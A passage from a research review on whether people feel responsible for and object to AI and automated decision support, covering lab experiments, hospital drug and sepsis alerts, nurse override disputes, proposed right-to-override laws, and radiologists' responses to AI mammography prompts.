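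The wording of the question could produce some of this gap. On a single slider, any responsibility that participants withhold from the AI goes to the person. Someone who thinks software can't be blamed for anything has to move the slider towards the human, even if they feel no guiltier than they would working with a colleague. The loan studies therefore measure how people divide blame, which isn't quite the same as how much of it they feel. The drone experiment used separate scales, so everyone's ratings could rise or fall together.

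The person's role probably explains more of the conflict. Faas and colleagues varied how much choice the overseer had and kept the AI the same. Nyilasy and colleagues varied the partner and left the employee's powers vague, so readers could assume the employee was free to question the AI. They propose that people see an AI as bound by its instructions and hold the human responsible as the one who could have acted otherwise. In their second study, this perceived autonomy statistically accounted for 44% of the gap. The same explanation predicts the drone result, because an overseer with only one available action could hardly have acted otherwise. It also fits the flight-simulator finding that sense of agency falls as automation increases.

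The difference in task is harder to rule out. The drone overseers worked under time pressure and experienced a crash, while the others imagined working in a bank. An experiment could settle this by using the same task throughout, varying whether the partner is an AI or a colleague and whether the participant has the right to override, and measuring each party's responsibility separately. If role is the main explanation, people without an override right should feel less responsible with either partner.

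Even if people feel responsible when working with an AI, they may not check its work any better. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, told them at random that the score came from a person or an AI, and let them correct it. The experts were significantly more likely to accept a score that was too harsh when they believed it came from AI, as Dolan (2026) reports in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. If working with an AI made people more careful as well as more willing to take the blame, the experts should have been less likely to accept those scores.

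### When permission to override comes

Some employers may want new staff to follow a system until they have learned the job. Frank Ma, Stijn Masschelein and Vincent Chong tested a version of this in *Incentive Contracts and the Timing to Introduce Flexibility on Employee Learning*. Their 161 participants completed a series of online tasks. According to HCAMag's *AI made better with a human touch*, they could use an AI tool's output or override it and rely on intuition built up over repeated rounds. The experiment varied whether participants received the right to override early or late, and how they were paid.

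According to the University of Auckland's *Early autonomy over AI boosts employee motivation* (2024), participants given an early right to override the AI were more motivated and learned more, especially when they also had incentive pay. Delaying that right reduced motivation. The university gives no effect sizes, so the benefit may be small.

Ma suggests that early permission gives people more opportunities to override the system, and that pay makes them try harder to get the final decision right. In the process they learn how the system reaches its decisions, which should help them judge whether it is right. But people who get permission early also get more practice at overriding, so their advantage might disappear once the others have had as many attempts.

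Members of the delayed group started under a rule that blocked every override. Once both groups had permission to override, the researchers could have compared how often each objected to wrong outputs. This would show whether being unable to override the system at first makes people less likely to object later. The university's account covers motivation, learning and performance but not this comparison.

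People who are free to depart from a machine's advice don't necessarily learn when to do so. *Does Autonomy Make People Try Less Hard?* reports an online forecasting experiment in which participants with full control over how much weight to give AI advice tended to stay close to the weight they first chose.

### Bankers with the final say

Professionals who are free to override an AI's advice do use that freedom. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-stage study at one of Germany's largest savings banks. In the first stage, 27 experienced bankers each assessed ten personal loans, once alone and once after seeing an AI's estimate of the default risk. They earned money for correct recommendations and had the final say over the advice.

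The bankers' final recommendations matched the AI's in 70% of 270 cases. Their recommendations were 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). But with only 27 bankers, the result is also compatible with a loss of about 8 points. The bankers saw the AI's risk rating but not its recommendation on whether to invest, so they could depart from that recommendation without openly contradicting it.

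In the second stage, the researchers gave the advice to bank customers who were deciding whether to invest in ten of the loans, and analysed the choices of 130 of them. Where the advice was identical, customers followed it 79% of the time if they believed a banker had worked with the AI, and 68% if they believed it came from the AI alone. Across all ten loans, after adjusting for differences in the advice and the customers, the gap was 15.5 percentage points. On the riskier loans it was 21 points. Customers who thought the advice came from a banker alone followed it about as readily as those who believed a banker had worked with the AI, so they seem to have valued the banker's involvement rather than the combination. In an online repeat with 87 people and identical advice throughout, the gap was smaller, at 71% against 65%.

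The extra trust helped in this study because seven of the ten recommendations were right. But customers can't see how much power the banker has. They might trust the advice just as much if the bank routinely refused its bankers' overrides. The banker's name would then discourage customers from questioning a decision the banker had not really made. The study tests how a human's final say affects the people who receive the advice. Nobody overruled the bankers, and the study did not track whether the bankers became more or less willing to depart from the AI.

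### Who sees the disagreement

People with the last word may still use it badly if they worry about how their choice looks to others. David Almog, the lead author of the tennis study, tested this in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*. His 220 participants sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories. After each answer, they saw an AI's suggestion and could switch to it. Everyone then joined a short video call to learn whether they had won a $5 bonus, which depended on the accuracy of one randomly chosen answer. Half knew in advance that the caller would also compare their rate of switching to the average.

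Expecting that comparison reduced switching by 4.5 percentage points, from about 45% of rounds, and accuracy by 2.7 points, from about 82%. If the two groups' first answers were equally good, participants gave about six fewer correct answers for every ten switches they didn't make. The caller had no power over their pay, and few would have met the caller again. Participants who expected the comparison were 55% more likely to feel uncomfortable about the call.

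In a later experiment, reported in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 American remote workers for a similar task and offered a possible contract extension based on an evaluator's feedback. Workers used the AI's recommendations less when the evaluator could see them doing so, and they performed worse as a result. They had reason to worry about being seen, because an earlier version of the paper, *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), reports that when rehired workers rated other people's records, they penalised three additional uses of AI advice slightly more than one wrong answer.

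Other evaluators penalize people for overriding the AI. BlueSky Thinking's *Workers are punished for overriding AI decisions* describes an experiment by Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam, who found that workers were often penalized for disregarding AI recommendations even when their own decisions turned out better. These findings are compatible if evaluators in some jobs see following the AI as lazy, while those in others see overriding it as reckless. The first attitude would encourage people to object to the AI. The second would discourage them, much as a judge may follow a risk score to avoid blame.

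Almog's experiments support the idea that people avoid whichever choice looks worse, as tennis officials seemed to. But his participants avoided being seen relying on a machine. Nobody publicly overruled their answers, so the experiments don't test whether people object less after a machine has publicly proved them wrong.

People can also find it easier to disagree with AI systems when the systems' answers differ. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants answered a question, saw three AI predictions and could then change their answer. When one prediction differed from the other two, participants more often kept a correct first answer. They were also less likely to switch when the advice would have corrected a mistake, so their decisions were not necessarily more accurate. In signal detection terms, a split among the predictions seems to lower people's threshold for objecting without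 clearly improving their ability to tell good advice from bad.

### The missing experiment

No experiment found for this report randomly assigned people to be overruled and then counted their objections in a later task. *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks* (Abel, Dawi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but it measured effort after a bad rating. The study asked 1,491 volunteers to write fundraising messages for a charity that tackles food shortages, and randomly told each volunteer that either people or an AI would rate the messages. About a week later, 1,331 of them learned whether their message had scored above or below the median and could then write a campaign slogan for no pay.

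Among volunteers who had not been offered performance pay for the first task, those with a below-median rating from the AI spent 12.7 seconds (20%) less on the slogan than those with a below-median rating from people. This evidence is weak, because a closely related estimate in the same paper, 12.6 seconds with a standard error of 7.7, falls just short of statistical significance. The ratings also depended on what the volunteers had written, so the experiment can compare a low rating from an AI with one from people but can't cleanly measure the effect of the low rating itself.

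Volunteers who were less committed to the cause spent 12% to 14% less time on their first message, before any verdict, when they expected an AI to rate it. Tennis officials showed no general loss of care under review. This may be because the volunteers doubted that the AI could recognise a good message, whereas the officials had little reason to doubt Hawk-Eye. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) reports in its title that workers managed by AI didn't lose motivation either.

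*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) provides direct evidence about the futility of objecting. In group discussions, an AI passed on junior members' objections anonymously so that they could disagree more safely. The groups' decisions still followed the majority, and juniors said they felt frustrated and ignored. But other people had overruled them, while the AI only relayed their objections, and their reported feelings don't show how often they objected afterwards.

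An experiment that tested the whole sequence would need three stages:

1. Participants check a machine's outputs, some of which contain planted errors, and rate how sure they are that each one is wrong. Every objection stands. This gives each person's starting threshold and discrimination.
2. The experimenter refuses a random share of one group's objections, whether or not they are right, and accepts all of the other group's. Half of each group also learns which of its objections were correct.
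3. Everyone checks a new set of outputs with a free override right and a clear promise that every objection will stand.

Refusals need to be random because a real employer is more likely to refuse bad objections, so the effect of being refused is hard to separate from the effect of poor judgment. Telling only some people whether they were right separates discouragement from learning. The promise in the third stage is needed because people who stop objecting when objections are useless are behaving sensibly. If they keep quiet after the rule has changed, being overruled has had a lasting effect. The confidence ratings would still let researchers estimate discrimination for people who stop objecting altogether.

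Researchers could add groups to test whether it matters if a machine or a manager refuses, and whether colleagues can see the refusal. The basic experiment need not be large. Suppose participants catch 60% of errors on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between people, and each person sees 20 planted errors in the third stage. With about 80 people per group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point fall in the share of errors caught, at the 5% significance level. Four groups would require about 320 people, fewer than the 360 in the cancellation-letter experiment.

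## Hospital alerts that staff may dismiss, and alerts they may not

Hospitals already use both arrangements that such an experiment would compare, although nobody assigns staff to them at random. A doctor who gets a computer warning when ordering a drug can usually dismiss it with a click, but a nurse who gets a sepsis alert, which warns of a life-threatening response to infection, may need a doctor's consent to ignore it. Research on drug warnings covers well over a million alerts, while the evidence on nurses comes mostly from their own accounts. Neither body of evidence tracks whether staff who are refused an override object the next time they have the chance.

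### Drug alerts that a click can dismiss

Drug alerts are much simpler than most of what people now call AI. Prescribing software checks each order against rules about allergies, doses, kidney function and other medicines, and interrupts the prescriber when an order breaks a rule. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. Pharmacists and doctors who checked the patients' records judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. Prescribers' most common reasons for overriding an alert were that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

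We can't tell from ranges this wide whether prescribers dismiss the right alerts. Comparing different alerts in the same place is more useful. Nanji and colleagues recorded several kinds of alert in outpatient practices between 2009 and 2011, in a study that Poly and colleagues include.

| Subject of the alert | Prescribers overrode | Overrides judged appropriate | Alerts deserving action that got it, at most |
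|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's allergy | 77% | 92% | 78% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 93% |
| Drug outside the preferred list | 85% | 57% | 29% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% | 30% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 60% | 12% | 43% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 24% |

The last column is calculated from the other two by assuming that every alert prescribers accepted warranted action, which favors the prescribers. For example, out of 1,000 alerts about drug interactions, prescribers would override 602, and reviewers would consider 530 of those overrides inappropriate. If the 398 accepted alerts all warranted action, prescribers acted on 398 of the 928 alerts that did, or 43%.

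Prescribers overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts almost equally often, but reviewers agreed with about nine in ten of the allergy overrides and only one in eight of the kidney overrides. Had prescribers weighed each alert, they would presumably have heeded more of the kidney alerts. But they accepted most warnings about duplicate drugs, so they weren't dismissing every alert automatically.

The reviewers' standards account for some of these results. Across the studies, reviewers judged between 0% and 95% of interaction overrides appropriate. Reviewers within a study mostly agreed, so different studies may have applied different rules, though their patients and software also differed. The studies also focused on grading overrides, but calculating discrimination requires grading accepted alerts as well.

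### Overload or habit

Hospitals usually blame high override rates on alert fatigue, which can mean two things. Clinicians may get more alerts than they can sort and stop separating useful ones from useless ones, or they may respond well to a new alert at first and gradually stop noticing it. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City from 2010 to mid-2013.

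The typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening, and accepted 19% of them. More than a quarter of the reminders were repeats, shown to the same clinician for the same patient within a year. The acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each five-point rise in the share of repeats. It did not vary with the number of patients a clinician saw. These results support the explanation that clinicians dismiss reminders because they are overloaded with uninformative ones.

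Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which fits the overload explanation less well. The comparison is also between different clinicians, so those who got many reminders may have differed in ways that the records don't capture. Adding reminders to one clinician's screen might have a smaller effect than this comparison suggests.

Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders among 46 clinicians to test whether dismissing alerts becomes a habit. Acceptance didn't show the decline that gradual desensitisation would produce. But they also cite an earlier study in which the response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, so desensitisation may depend on the alert. The lack of a decline also doesn't rule out habit, because clinicians who already dismissed thousands of reminders a year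 could have dismissed the new ones out of habit from the first day.

Drug alerts in the same clinics were close to useless, with physicians accepting about 0.2% of them and nurse practitioners 0.9%. At rates this low, nobody can tell from the records whether clinicians could still tell good alerts from bad ones. The same problem arises at the opposite extreme, with the overseer who never objects.

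### Judgment or reflex

Staff sometimes dismiss an alert only to put it off, and a log of overrides doesn't distinguish this from disagreement. Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018), in *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, had observers watch 18 staff on three heart wards in a London hospital. Staff overrode 77 of 119 alerts, according to the counts in the paper's results, which don't match the total in its abstract. They overrode 80% of alerts during ward rounds and 51% at other times.

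Staff overrode an alert asking them to assess the patient's risk of blood clots 14 times out of 15 on ward rounds and 6 times out of 19 at other times. They said they had no time for the assessment before the round moved to the next patient, so they did it in the afternoon. Many also thought the alert contained no new information. The senior doctors leading the rounds chose the treatment but didn't see the alerts, so the junior doctors who responded to the alerts were often not the ones who had made the decision.

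Staff have little time for judgment in any case. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026) cites figures from a large academic health system where pop-ups interrupted hospital staff 53,106 times a month and took up about 71 hours of their time. That is an average of just under five seconds per alert, which may be enough to deal with a familiar false alarm but not to reconsider a prescription.

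The freedom to dismiss alerts doesn't seem to create the reflex to dismiss them by itself. Prescribers in the outpatient study had the same freedom over duplicate-drug warnings and used it sparingly. The reflex seems to develop when staff have that freedom and most of the alerts they see are irrelevant. It then damages oversight as much as automatic obedience would, because clinicians who dismiss every alert are as unable to separate good alerts from bad as those who accept every alert, though the two groups let different errors through.

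Being free to dismiss alerts can also leave staff feeling that objecting is futile. Khan and Schnipper interviewed 22 people at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston between September 2023 and March 2024, including 15 clinicians who received alerts. One said an alert kept returning even after colleagues had written to the pharmacy explaining why they were overriding it. A doctor who helped design the alerts said users could report problems only through a comment box, and that most of the comments were angry. A member of the information systems team considered an alert "a really good" one if clinicians accepted it 20% of the time.

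These clinicians could almost always override the software when they disagreed with it, at least for the patient in front of them, but the software didn't change as a result. Someone in that position has little reason to write a careful objection instead of just clicking past the alert. The interviews can't show how common this experience is, because an email to about 444 clinicians produced only four volunteers, and the other eleven participants joined after colleagues suggested that they might be interested.

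### Making an alert harder to dismiss

A hospital that thinks its staff override alerts too often can require them to give a reason. In London, the blood-clot alert appeared each time staff prescribed a medicine for a patient who had not been assessed. The order wouldn't go through until they completed the assessment or selected an override and gave a reason. One prescriber told Bell and colleagues about entering a list of drugs and forgetting to select the override for one of them, a potassium replacement, which went unordered until a colleague asked about it.

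Requiring prescribers to respond to an alert can still prevent mistakes. Bell and colleagues cite research by Scott and colleagues in which prescribers made 3.6 times as many errors when alerts required no action as when alerts required one. Requiring a response therefore seems useful for dangerous orders, but harmful if it interrupts every order.

A hard stop is an alert that blocks an action and that staff can't dismiss. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) ran a randomised trial of a near hard stop, which prescribers could override only in limited circumstances. The alert was meant to prevent a dangerous combination of drugs. Clinicians who received it complied more often than those who didn't. But it also delayed treatment for patients who needed the drugs, so the trial ended early.

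Higher compliance shows that the block was effective, but not that clinicians came to agree with the rule, because people who can't easily refuse will comply either way. The trial also didn't establish whether the block changed their willingness to object elsewhere. A hospital could find out cheaply by repeating the trial with a safer alert, comparing how often the two groups later overrode ordinary alerts, and having pharmacists grade a sample of those decisions. Because clinicians would be randomly assigned, a difference in later overrides would be good evidence that losing the right to object to one alert changes how clinicians respond to others.

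Hospitals have reasons to want hard stops despite the risks. A member of an alert committee told Khan and Schnipper that colleagues favoured aggressive alerts because they didn't trust clinicians to do the right thing. Another said the committee had to argue with patient safety staff, who preferred too many alerts to too few. Some clinicians partly agreed. One was happy for an alert to require a response before anything else could happen, if the danger was serious.

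### Nurses and sepsis alerts

Sepsis kills quickly and early treatment matters, so hospitals often attach a protocol to the alert. When the software flags a patient, the nurse is supposed to draw blood, give fluids or call a doctor. A nurse who objects is then disagreeing with the hospital's instructions as well as the software's prediction.

In 2023, a nurse at UC Davis Health in California drew blood after a sepsis alert she was sure was wrong. She believed she needed a doctor's approval to depart from the protocol, while the hospital called its protocols recommendations. Both could have been right if the policy let nurses depart from the protocol but the ward expected them to ask first. Drawing the blood took a few minutes and meant a needle stick for the patient, while asking would have meant interrupting a doctor and taking responsibility for her judgment that the alert was wrong.

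Her compliance would have looked like agreement in the hospital's records, and a manager might have counted it as evidence that the system was useful. Unlike a dismissal, the blood test could show whether the alert had been right. But neither she nor the hospital learned what would have happened if she had objected.

Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Henderson, Nevada, did object. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's system flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse, who directed the other nurses, told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and warned that her failing kidneys couldn't clear the fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the instruction because of the alert,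 and Hart refused.

A doctor overheard the argument and ordered dopamine instead, which raised the woman's blood pressure without adding fluid. Hart believes this averted a complication that could have killed her. The hospital wouldn't discuss the case, but said AI supports its staff's judgment and doesn't replace it.

The alert may have been correct. Low blood pressure is a common sign of sepsis, and nothing in Hart's account shows that the woman didn't have sepsis. He disputed the treatment that the protocol attached to the alert. A sepsis flag can be accurate and still lead to a harmful order, so an override button on the flag wouldn't necessarily have helped him. He needed someone with the authority to change the treatment, and such a person happened to be close enough to hear him.

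Hart's refusal also shows that restricting the right to override doesn't stop everyone from objecting. He had worked at the hospital for years, he could see the catheter, and the danger was immediate. The UC Davis nurse was just as sure of her judgment, but going along risked much less harm, which may be why she complied and Hart refused. Neither account includes a later alert, so we can't tell whether the nurse became less willing to object or whether Hart, who won, became more willing.

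A rule can also require staff to check an alert without requiring them to agree with it. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that policy required bedside staff to evaluate every alert from a central monitoring team. He estimated that about half were false and said that the checks took nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser replied that care teams make the decisions and that it tests its tools rigorously. If Mitchell's estimate is right, about half the alerts were real, and nurses who stopped checking would miss them. But checking takes time from other patients, and the alert system doesn't measure that effect.

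### How many nurses need permission

The National Nurses United survey has the only figures on nurses' rights to override AI, but they cover only the roughly 250 nurses who said AI had prompted them towards bad choices for their patients. About 85 of them needed permission to override it, 78 could not override it at all, and 43 could override it without permission.

Restrictions are probably less common among nurses overall than in that group. A nurse who could quickly dismiss a bad prompt would be less likely to remember it as having pushed her towards a bad choice, and so less likely to be among the 250. The union also has an interest in the answer, because it campaigns for stronger override rights and its California affiliate co-sponsored a bill to protect them. The nurses' reports may still be true, but a hospital regulator who wanted to know how many nurses need permission would have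 to ask a random sample of all nurses.

Nurses at UC Davis raised objections through their union before anyone was overruled at a bedside. In 2023 the hospital introduced BioButton, a chest sensor that tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing, on its bone marrow transplant unit. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, used a right in the union's contract to request a formal discussion before the rollout. She told Scientific American that managers treated nurses who raised questions as resistant to technology. She also found the alerts vague and said they often led nowhere.

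The hospital stopped using the sensors after about a year. Beebe said that nurses were noticing deterioration in the sickest patients much faster than the device did. The hospital said it had run the sensors alongside its existing monitors and found no clear advantage. The nurses' complaints may not have influenced its decision. But the trial let the hospital compare what each method had caught, which a single override never does.

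### When the alert is right

Nurses' stories of wrong alerts are a biased sample, since few people contact a reporter to say that the software was right and they were wrong. Research on drug alerts provides some balance. Only five of the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed examined harm from inappropriate overrides, but all five reported an increase in adverse drug effects.

Sepsis software can also detect cases that staff miss. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, alerts clinicians to possible sepsis and prompts them to confirm or dismiss the alert. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) found that patients with sepsis were less likely to die in hospital when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did. If the alert caused the difference, some clinicians who delayed were wrong to do so.

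The comparison wasn't randomised, so the result may have other explanations. Clinicians may confirm alerts fastest for patients whose sepsis is obvious and easiest to treat, or on wards with enough staff. The researchers adjusted for differences between patients, but records rarely capture everything a clinician sees. Even taken at face value, the result doesn't support blocking overrides, because clinicians in the study were free to dismiss the TREWS alert.

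Accuracy also varies between products. Many American hospitals adopted a sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of medical records software, and later evaluations found it substantially less accurate than advertised. Epic told Scientific American that studies in clinical settings had found better outcomes with its model, and that a second version performs better. Clinicians interviewed in Boston rarely found sepsis alerts accurate or informative, and one doubted that the alerts had ever revealed a new case. Several still thought that alerts for such a dangerous condition should err on the side of false alarms.

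That preference makes sense if an alert leads only to a quick examination or a blood test, because a missed case of sepsis does far more harm than an unnecessary test. It makes less sense when the alert leads straight to treatment. Fluids for a patient on dialysis can be as dangerous as the delay the protocol is meant to prevent. How readily a nurse should object therefore depends on what the protocol requires next, and a hospital can't decide this from the alert's accuracy alone.

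### Two bills to protect overrides

American lawmakers have responded to such cases with bills to protect clinicians who override AI systems. In October 2025, U.S. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Right to Override Act* (S. 2997). In California, Assemblymember Liz Ortega wrote a similar bill, AB 2575, which the legislature passed in 2026.

| | Right to Override Act (S. 2997) | California's AB 2575 |
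|---|---|---|
| Conduct the retaliation rule would protect | Overriding an output | Overriding an output or relying on it |
| Employer could not punish a worker | because of an override that followed the Act's rules | solely because of either choice |
| Data on who overrides | No sharing of data on identifiable people, with exceptions | No such rule in the committee analysis of April 2026 |
| Complaints of retaliation go to | US Department of Labor | State Labor Commissioner |
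| Status | Referred to a Senate committee on 9 October 2025 | Vetoed on 30 September 2026 |

The federal bill defines an override as a decision contrary to the system's output. Employers would have to let health professionals override the system whenever they judged it appropriate for the patient and were acting within their scope of practice. The ban on retaliation would cover penalties such as dismissal, discipline, a worse schedule, a poor performance review or a missed promotion. Fines could reach $76,987 per violation, and ten times that for repeat violations. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

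The bill's definition of a health professional includes people whom insurers employ to decide on coverage, so it might cover staff like the NaviHealth case managers. It is less clear that the bill would have protected Hart, because the system only flagged sepsis, while he refused a treatment that the protocol required and a charge nurse had ordered. His lawyer could argue that the protocol was part of the decision support system, since the bill also covers algorithms based on clinical guidelines. The hospital could answer that he had disobeyed the charge nurse rather than the system.

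Nurses may object less if they know a manager can see their override rates and rank them. S. 2997 would therefore prohibit sharing data on how often a particular professional, or a group small enough for its members to be identified, departs from the system. Employers could still review how the system performs. They could also disclose the data when informing a patient about a decision, or in legal proceedings over malpractice, negligence or a breach of the law. Clinicians' override records could therefore still be used against them in malpractice suits, a risk that matters even more to doctors who read medical images with AI.

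This secrecy can make it harder for clinicians to learn from their overrides and for researchers to study them. Clinicians learn only if someone tells them which overrides were right, and the bill leaves it unclear whether showing a nurse her own record counts as sharing it. Researchers have to follow the same people over time to find out whether they object less after a refusal. They could perhaps use records without names, but people on a small ward are easy to identify.

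California's bill dealt more directly with blame. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026) explains that the bill would have stopped developers and users of a system from arguing that a health worker's failure to override it was a "superseding cause" of the harm, meaning a later event that releases an earlier party from liability. Without such a rule, a hospital can urge nurses to follow an alert and then argue in court that a nurse should have ignored it. Protecting workers who rely on the system as well as those who override it would have served the same purpose, because neither choice would have been safer for them than the other.

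The California Nurses Association and the state's labor federation sponsored the bill, while associations representing doctors, hospitals and insurers opposed it. The California Hospital Association objects in its *Bill Tracker* that hospitals couldn't have taken action against a worker who overrode a system "even when a patient is harmed". After amendments in late April, according to the California Legislature, the ban covered only retaliation based "solely" on the worker's choice. That would have let hospitals discipline someone for careless treatment, but they could also have looked for another reason to punish a worker who overrode a system.

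Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill because it would have asked the Labor Commissioner to decide questions about clinical standards outside the office's expertise, as Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports. His veto message didn't discuss the liability rule. His objection is serious because a hospital accused of punishing an override will usually say that it punished bad care, and someone then has to decide whether the care was bad. The federal bill has the same problem because it would send retaliation complaints to the Department of Labor.

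On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgment when they use decision support. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) presents this as "empowering doctors to make the final call". California clinicians therefore have a legal basis for exercising their own judgment, but not the specific protection from retaliation that AB 2575 would have added. Johnson's *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (2026) reports that unions won seven of the nine AI bills they sought, and both vetoed bills were meant to protect health workers.

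Rules against retaliation can reduce the fear of objecting, but they do little for a nurse who asks a doctor for permission and is refused. She keeps her job and her schedule, so nobody has retaliated, but she may still decide not to ask again. The federal bill separately requires that professionals be free to override, which would matter more to her because it would seem to remove the need for consent within her scope of practice. She would then be about as free to dismiss sepsis alerts as prescribers are to dismiss drug alerts. If sepsis alerts were as frequent and as often irrelevant as drug alerts, she might soon dismiss them in five seconds, as prescribers do.

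## Radiologists and endoscopists who keep the final word over AI

Doctors who read medical images with AI can usually override it as freely as prescribers dismiss drug alerts. But a conflicting AI result is harder to dismiss than a drug alert, because the software marks a particular spot in an image the doctor has just examined. Nobody overrules these doctors, so their behaviour shows how people respond when an AI's output conflicts with their judgement and they keep the final say.

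### Prompts after a normal reading

In Germany's breast-screening programme, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either finds something suspicious, a conference of radiologists decides whether to recall her for tests. The PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), followed 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Radiologists chose whether to use AI-supported software for each examination.

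One feature of the software, the "safety net", shows nothing while the radiologist reads. If the radiologist marks an examination as normal but the AI rates it highly suspicious, an alert appears and highlights the suspicious region. The radiologist has to look again and accept or reject the prompt. The person decides before the AI steps in, as in tennis, but here also has the final say.

At least one radiologist used the software for 260,739 of the women.

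| Safety net in the AI group | Examinations |
|---|---|
| AI rated the examination highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist had marked it normal, so the alert appeared | 2,233 |
| Radiologist changed the reading | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled for tests | 541 |
| Breast cancer diagnosed | 204 |

Radiologists changed their reading after 48% of the alerts and overrode the other 1,156. They seem to have considered the alerts carefully, since their median reading time was 99 seconds for safety-net examinations and 30 seconds for those the AI did not classify. Of the women recalled after a radiologist accepted an alert, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in the AI group.

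Nobody yet knows how many of the overrides were right. If radiologists had accepted prompts at random, cancer would have been as common among the rejected prompts as among the accepted ones, and radiologists would have missed about 219 cases. The real number is probably lower, because radiologists had looked at each of these examinations twice. Eisemann and colleagues plan to check them over two to three years of follow-up.

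The researchers say the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the second radiologist might have caught some of them. Those cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, and the overall comparison supports a gain of roughly that size. After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. But 61 of the 204 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become dangerous, so some of the women may have had treatment they didn't need.

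Radiologists also disagreed with the AI in the other direction, sending 8,032 examinations that it had tagged as normal to the conference, which led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses. They referred 5.2% of the tagged examinations, almost the same as the 5.1% in the control group, so the tag doesn't seem to have discouraged objections. The comparison is rough, because radiologists could see the tags before choosing their software, and often only one of the two readers used the AI.

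Some radiologists used the AI software to read the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to other software without alerts for the rest. They gave practical reasons, such as better zoom and easier sharing of annotations with colleagues. Still, a doctor who can choose when to see the AI's alerts can avoid disagreements without recording an override. The switching also biased the comparison between the groups, which the researchers corrected by weighting the data.

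### What jurors think of a doctor who disagreed

A radiologist who rejects a correct AI prompt may later have to explain that decision in court. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, published in NEJM AI, in which more than 1,300 adults acted as jurors. They read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. One group heard nothing about AI. Four other groups learned that the radiologist had used AI, which had either found the problem or missed it too, and some of these groups also learned how often the AI was wrong.

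In the brain-bleed case, 56% of jurors sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI. Nearly three-quarters did so when the AI had found the bleed, and half when the AI had also missed it. Disagreeing with a correct AI therefore hurt the radiologist's defense much more than agreeing with a wrong one helped it. With no more than about 270 people in each group, the six-point benefit from agreement could easily be due to chance.

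Telling jurors about the AI's errors helped the radiologist. When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed, support for the patient fell from half to a third once jurors learned the AI's false omission rate, which is the share of its all-clear results that are wrong. Bernstein suggests that people tend to assume AI gets everything right, and that they sympathise more with radiologists who contradict it once they know it makes mistakes.

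The false-alarm rate matters when judging a radiologist who rejected an AI flag. In PRAIM, about four in five of the flags that radiologists accepted led to no cancer diagnosis. A juror who knew this would more easily see why a careful radiologist might reject one.

It also matters whether radiologists read the scan before seeing the AI's result. In a follow-up published in March 2026, 282 mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a bleed that AI flagged. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the flag already showing. That fell to 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the flag. The German safety net requires radiologists to read both before and after, so it may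 protect doctors who disagree with the AI as well as catch cancers.

Doctors judge their colleagues in a similar way. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 2,808 people about a doctor whose cancer patient had come to harm after chemotherapy. The participants included physicians in Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts. A hospital AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

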